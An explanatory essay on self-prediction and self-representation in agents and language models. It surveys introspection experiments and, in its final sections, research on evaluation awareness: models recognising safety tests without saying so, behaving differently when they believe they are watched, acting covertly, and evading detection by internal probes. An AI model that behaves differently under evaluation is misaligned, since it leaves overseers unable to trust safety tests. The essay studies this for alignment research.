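Self-prediction could matter more when other agents are making predictions too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents in this situation. Standard reinforcement learning theory treats the agent's way of choosing actions as separate from the world it predicts. In the new theory, the agent considers possible *universes* that each include the agent itself. It predicts both its own actions and what it will perceive, and revises its beliefs as it observes them.

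This matters in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which two copies of the same program play against each other. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own will defect, because it gets more that way whatever the other does. Now suppose the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, and expects the two to match with probability *m*:

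- If it cooperates, it expects 3*m* points.
- If it defects, it expects *m* + 5(1 − *m*) points, which is 5 − 4*m*.

Cooperating is better if *m* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. For identical copies in the same situation, *m* is 1, so the agent expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* might predict itself perfectly and still defect, because although it accepts that its twin will make the same choice, its own choice doesn't cause the twin's. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends whichever action would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Their cooperation therefore depends on a disputed theory of rational choice as well as on self-prediction. Agents can also cooperate without self-prediction, since earlier theorists had designed agents that do so after reading each other's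 source code.

The theory also explains why an agent might expect others to resemble it. Its agents start by giving higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. The agent therefore thinks others are more likely to be similar to it before it has observed any. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among those an agent considers, its predictions become accurate, even about agents that are predicting it. But their ideal agent considers every computable universe, which no computer could do.

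### Is predicting oneself enough?

Bennett (2026) argues in *No Selves, No Consciousness* that an agent could predict itself and still lack three important abilities: telling what it did from what it merely observed, making its reports understood, and committing itself in a way others can trust. According to Bennett, each ability requires a further "order" of self, and consciousness like ours needs all three. Bennett also objects to favouring short descriptions, because a description's length depends on the language it is in.

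Bennett's simulations test the second and third abilities. In one, a speaker has to convey a symbol to a listener who may decode it unexpectedly. A speaker that assumed the usual code succeeded 19 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for one that first sent two well-chosen test messages. In the other simulation, a system had to persuade someone to trust it. Promises that required no sacrifice never worked. When the system could make a sacrifice to give up its option of cheating, it won trust in 44 per cent of cases when the two would interact once, and in 95 per cent when they would interact five times.

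These results show that test messages and binding commitments are useful, but not that either requires a self, because the simulations add and remove the messages and commitments, never a self-representation. In the simplest version of the communication problem, half the listeners reverse every message. Bennett proves that a speaker who can't respond to a test does no better than chance, while one who responds can succeed every time. But the speaker could do this by sending a 1 first and, if it comes back as a 0, reversing every later message. A few lines of code could carry out this fixed rule without representing the speaker.

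Bennett could answer that any state which adjusts messages in this way is, by definition, a second-order self. A first-order self would need only a mark that distinguishes what the agent did from what it observed, and an electric fish's corollary discharge provides one for the fish's own pulses. On that reading, the proofs may well be right, but the selves they require can be as simple as a built-in point of view.

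## Do language models hold self-representations that change what they do?

Language models such as GPT-4o and Claude use the word "I" fluently, but this is weak evidence that they represent themselves. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. The text it learns from is full of people describing their own thoughts, plans and feelings, so a network could learn to write "I remember" and "I'm not sure" in the right places without remembering or doubting anything. Companies then train the network further to answer as a helpful assistant. When GPT-4o correctly writes that it is GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, it probably got this from its training or from the instructions it received, as Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looking Inward*.

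A model's self-report is better evidence of self-representation if changing the model's internal state would change the report. To show that the model also uses this information, researchers have to do what they do with animals, which is to alter the information and see whether behavior changes.

### What could "I" refer to?

When a model writes "I", the word could refer to the trained network, to one running conversation, or to the character whose lines the network is writing. The network is a large file of numbers, and a company may run thousands of copies of it at once. A running conversation is one copy processing one text. The character is the assistant, which has a name, manners and opinions. The network can drop this character to write a pirate's lines in a story, and a company can give the same character to a new network.

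"I have talked about nothing but cheese today" may be true of a conversation but false of the network, which is also discussing tax law with someone else. "I am being tested" is also about a conversation, because one copy of the network may be taking a safety test while another helps a customer. Like Lewis's two gods, a model that knew every fact about all these conversations would still not know which one it was in. It would have to work that out from the text it receives.

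A built-in point of view is enough for a language model to write an ordinary reply. The model doesn't have to work out where its answers will go, because each copy's words enter only its own conversation, just as each of Perry's hens feeds only herself.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about its own behavior that another model can't get by studying it. For example, they asked models what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

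At first the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models predicted the first model's answers to new sets of prompts.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
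|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without asking it anything about itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent.

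Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would answer and then picks out the second letter. This would explain why the models couldn't predict anything about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. But it would also mean that the model can predict its own answers without a representation of itself, because the same network makes the prediction and gives the answer. GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama with questions that were also worded as what "you" would answer, and it still predicted Llama less well than Llama did, so Llama's advantage may have come simply from being the network that gives those answers.

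The advantage was also narrow. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, but GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting this about Llama. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it, and what associations they would produce. The models generally did poorly, and larger ones weren't consistently better.

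Models can sometimes describe their own habits without having been told about them. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned a habit of risk-taking, and the models afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that a very small change to a network was enough to produce such self-descriptions. Adding a single pattern of activity reproduced nearly all of the effect, and different tasks had separate patterns.

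These models therefore don't seem to use one general self-model. Perhaps whatever makes a model more likely to choose risky options also makes it more likely to use words like "bold". If so, it might describe a stranger as bold too, in which case its self-description wouldn't be specifically about itself.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can also ask a model about its internal activity in the conversation it is having. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The main experiment had four steps:

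1. Record the network's activity when someone asks it about a word such as "dust", and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern for the concept of dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers can insert "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the pattern while the model answers. On others, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an insertion before mentioning the word, names the concept correctly and writes coherently.

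Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. Their reports of insertions were still informative, because none of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an insertion.

Lindsey tested whether the inserted patterns simply made the model more likely to answer "yes" by adding them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The model didn't answer "yes" more often. The pattern for "dust" might also have made the model more likely to write about dust, and claiming to detect a thought gave it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 to name any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

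Models may still make up much of what they write about the experience. Opus 4.1 described one inserted thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey treats such details as possible inventions. Random patterns with no known meaning also led the model to report an insertion in 9 of 100 trials, when they were strong enough. It named concepts for these as well, probably by guessing. Noticing that something is odd is evidently different from knowing what it is, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up from 2026, scores the two separately. (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also tells the model in advance that half the trials contain no insertion.)

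A model could detect an insertion with a fairly simple check for activity that the text doesn't explain, which would need only a built-in point of view.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can detect a concept inserted into its network without reporting it. Qwen-32B normally denied that anyone had inserted a concept earlier in the conversation. Its internal activity showed clear signs of detection, but these faded in the last layers before the output. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported inserted concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

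The document seems to have done more than persuade the model to claim that it can introspect. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the model wasn't simply answering "yes" more often. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 but still far from the 3.17 bits or so (log₂ 9) that perfect identification would carry if the nine were equally common.

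The network carried information about the insertion, but the assistant character denied it until the document changed the conversation. Lindsey also found that training the network further after it had learned to predict text made a large difference. Without that training, networks produced claims of an insertion about as often when there was none as when there was one.

### Whose word was "bread"?

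Lindsey also tested whether models use information about their own activity to recognise their own words. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into an answer by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, a technique called *prefilling*, and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model described the word as intended.

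This resembles an animal's problem of distinguishing changes it caused from other changes in the world. A false record of what the model had been about to write produced the specific mistake we would expect if the model relied on that record. This is good evidence that the record affects the answer, though a built-in point of view would again be enough to explain the result.

However, models may recognise prefilled text in other ways. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that style is a major cue. When a different model rephrased the reasoning in a prefilled answer, Anthropic's models became much better at detecting the prefill, but not consistently better at resisting its influence. Warning models about prefilling helped them detect more of it but also caused more false alarms. Some models returned to their usual behaviour after a prefill without identifying it as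 someone else's text.

### Which jobs to take

An agent that knows its own limits can avoid goals it is likely to fail at. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success, *p*, and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. If it declined, it got nothing. Accepting is therefore worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, dollars on average, so a model should accept whenever *p* is above 0.5 to maximize its expected profit.

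The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. All the models were overconfident and stayed so after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. Most also predicted better than chance which programming tasks they would get right.

Experience helped some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and made almost nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious, but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. Caution alone can raise profits. Suppose a model could complete 50 of 100 contracts. If it accepts 95, including all 50 it could complete, it earns $50 − $45, or $5. If it ranks the contracts the same way but accepts only the top 50, and can complete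 35 of them, it earns $35 − $15, or $20.

This comes closer to goal pursuit than predicting the second letter of an answer. Barkan and colleagues found that a model's estimate strongly predicted its decision, but they didn't alter the estimate directly, so both might come from an impression of how hard the job looks. That impression might also be about the job rather than the model, as Carruthers argues about monkeys that skip hard trials.

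*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that larger models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly, but had trouble estimating these probabilities accurately for new kinds of task. It also compares models predicting their own knowledge with models predicting another's, which bears on whether such estimates are specific to the model. Binder and colleagues describe the results of this comparison as mixed but generally positive.

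Researchers could test this with contracts by giving copies of a model the same false record of nine failures, telling some copies that the record was their own and others that it was a different model's. If the copies declined more contracts only when told the failures were their own, the model would be using the record as information about itself.

Working longer on a single task didn't reliably improve models' estimates either. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models long programming tasks and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the size of the error may be different in newer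 models.

### "This is a test"

A model's belief that it is being tested could affect almost anything it does. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. If models behave better in tests than in ordinary use, safety tests will be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

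Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

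Anyone who looked only at the second row would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests. Asking a model afterwards can also mislead, because the question may prompt it to notice something it had missed. Other 2026 models seem to recognise tests too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 per cent, though laboratories measure this in different ways.

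Heidari and colleagues looked inside six freely available models for signs that they recognise when they are being tested. They identified a pattern of activity associated with testing by comparing each network's responses to phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". When they compared a test question with an ordinary chat, the pattern at each network's best layer correctly identified the test question more than 70 per cent of the time. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did.

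The pattern might reflect style, because an exam question looks different from a chat. But when the researchers strengthened the pattern in four of the models, those models wrote more often about being tested. The pattern can therefore affect what a model writes, even though it usually doesn't lead the model to mention a test.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect of changing a similar pattern in both directions. For one set of artificial prompts, the table gives the percentage of responses that showed awareness of a test.

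| Model | Pattern weakened | No change | Pattern strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0.8% | 17.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 | 6.2% | 22.9% | 44.7% |
| Distill-Qwen | 0.9% | 11.7% | 27.9% |

### Does the belief change what models do?

Some experiments suggest that language models hold self-representations that change what they do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an Anthropic experiment in which weakening some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals made it mention tests less and misbehave more. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

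By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of freely available models when they added or removed statements about being tested in the models' reasoning. However, a model may still recognize that it is being tested after the statement is deleted, just as deleting one copy of a value from a network can leave another. The result is therefore good evidence that the written statements have little effect on those models' answers, but weaker evidence that recognizing a test has little effect.

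The belief's effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B sometimes described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its limits. It was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it described the request as a test of ability.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that some models continued to suspect a test and misbehave even after their instructions said they were in real use. A model hiding bad intentions should have behaved well if it thought researchers were watching. The paper proposes that the models were instead behaving as they thought safety researchers expected. In support of this, training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. If this explanation is right, believing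 that it is being tested can make a model behave worse.

So it makes little sense to expect evaluation awareness to have the same effect in all models. Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of its effect on safety-related behaviour vary from model to model, even when researchers strengthen or weaken the internal signal directly.

To detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B not to mention tests in its reasoning, but to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised one. The sign appeared in nearly all its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and in 15 per cent of its answers to ordinary chats. It appeared in only 3 per cent of its answers to one set of harmful requests, but in 94 per cent when the model was told in its instructions that the conversation was an evaluation.

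The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the network's activity, using several current methods that they had built on the original model, but none worked reliably. For now, if a 2026 model doesn't mention tests, that is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one, and looking inside the network can't settle whether it has.

### Whose test is it?

Even where evaluation awareness changes behaviour, it may not be a belief about the model itself. The signals that Anthropic weakened in Sonnet 4.5 included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. A reader can notice that a story is badly made up without forming any belief about her own situation. The scoring instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count a remark about being in a "sandbox" or a "simulated environment" as evaluation awareness. Such a remark is about the model's own situation, but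 an artificial setting needn't be a test.

The cues can also be shallow. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared, even in capable models, when researchers removed instructions about the model's own thinking. A model that relies on shallow cues may still hold a self-locating belief, just as a student can know she is in an exam because she sees a clock at the front of the hall.

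A better test would separate signs of a test from the fact of being tested. Researchers could ask a model to correct the spelling in a transcript of another model's safety test, which would be full of such signs. (They would be testing the proofreader too, so they would have to make its job look real.) If strengthening the pattern for being tested only makes text seem more like a test, the transcript alone should change how the proofreader behaves. A model with a self-locating belief should change its behaviour only when it seems to be the one taking the test.
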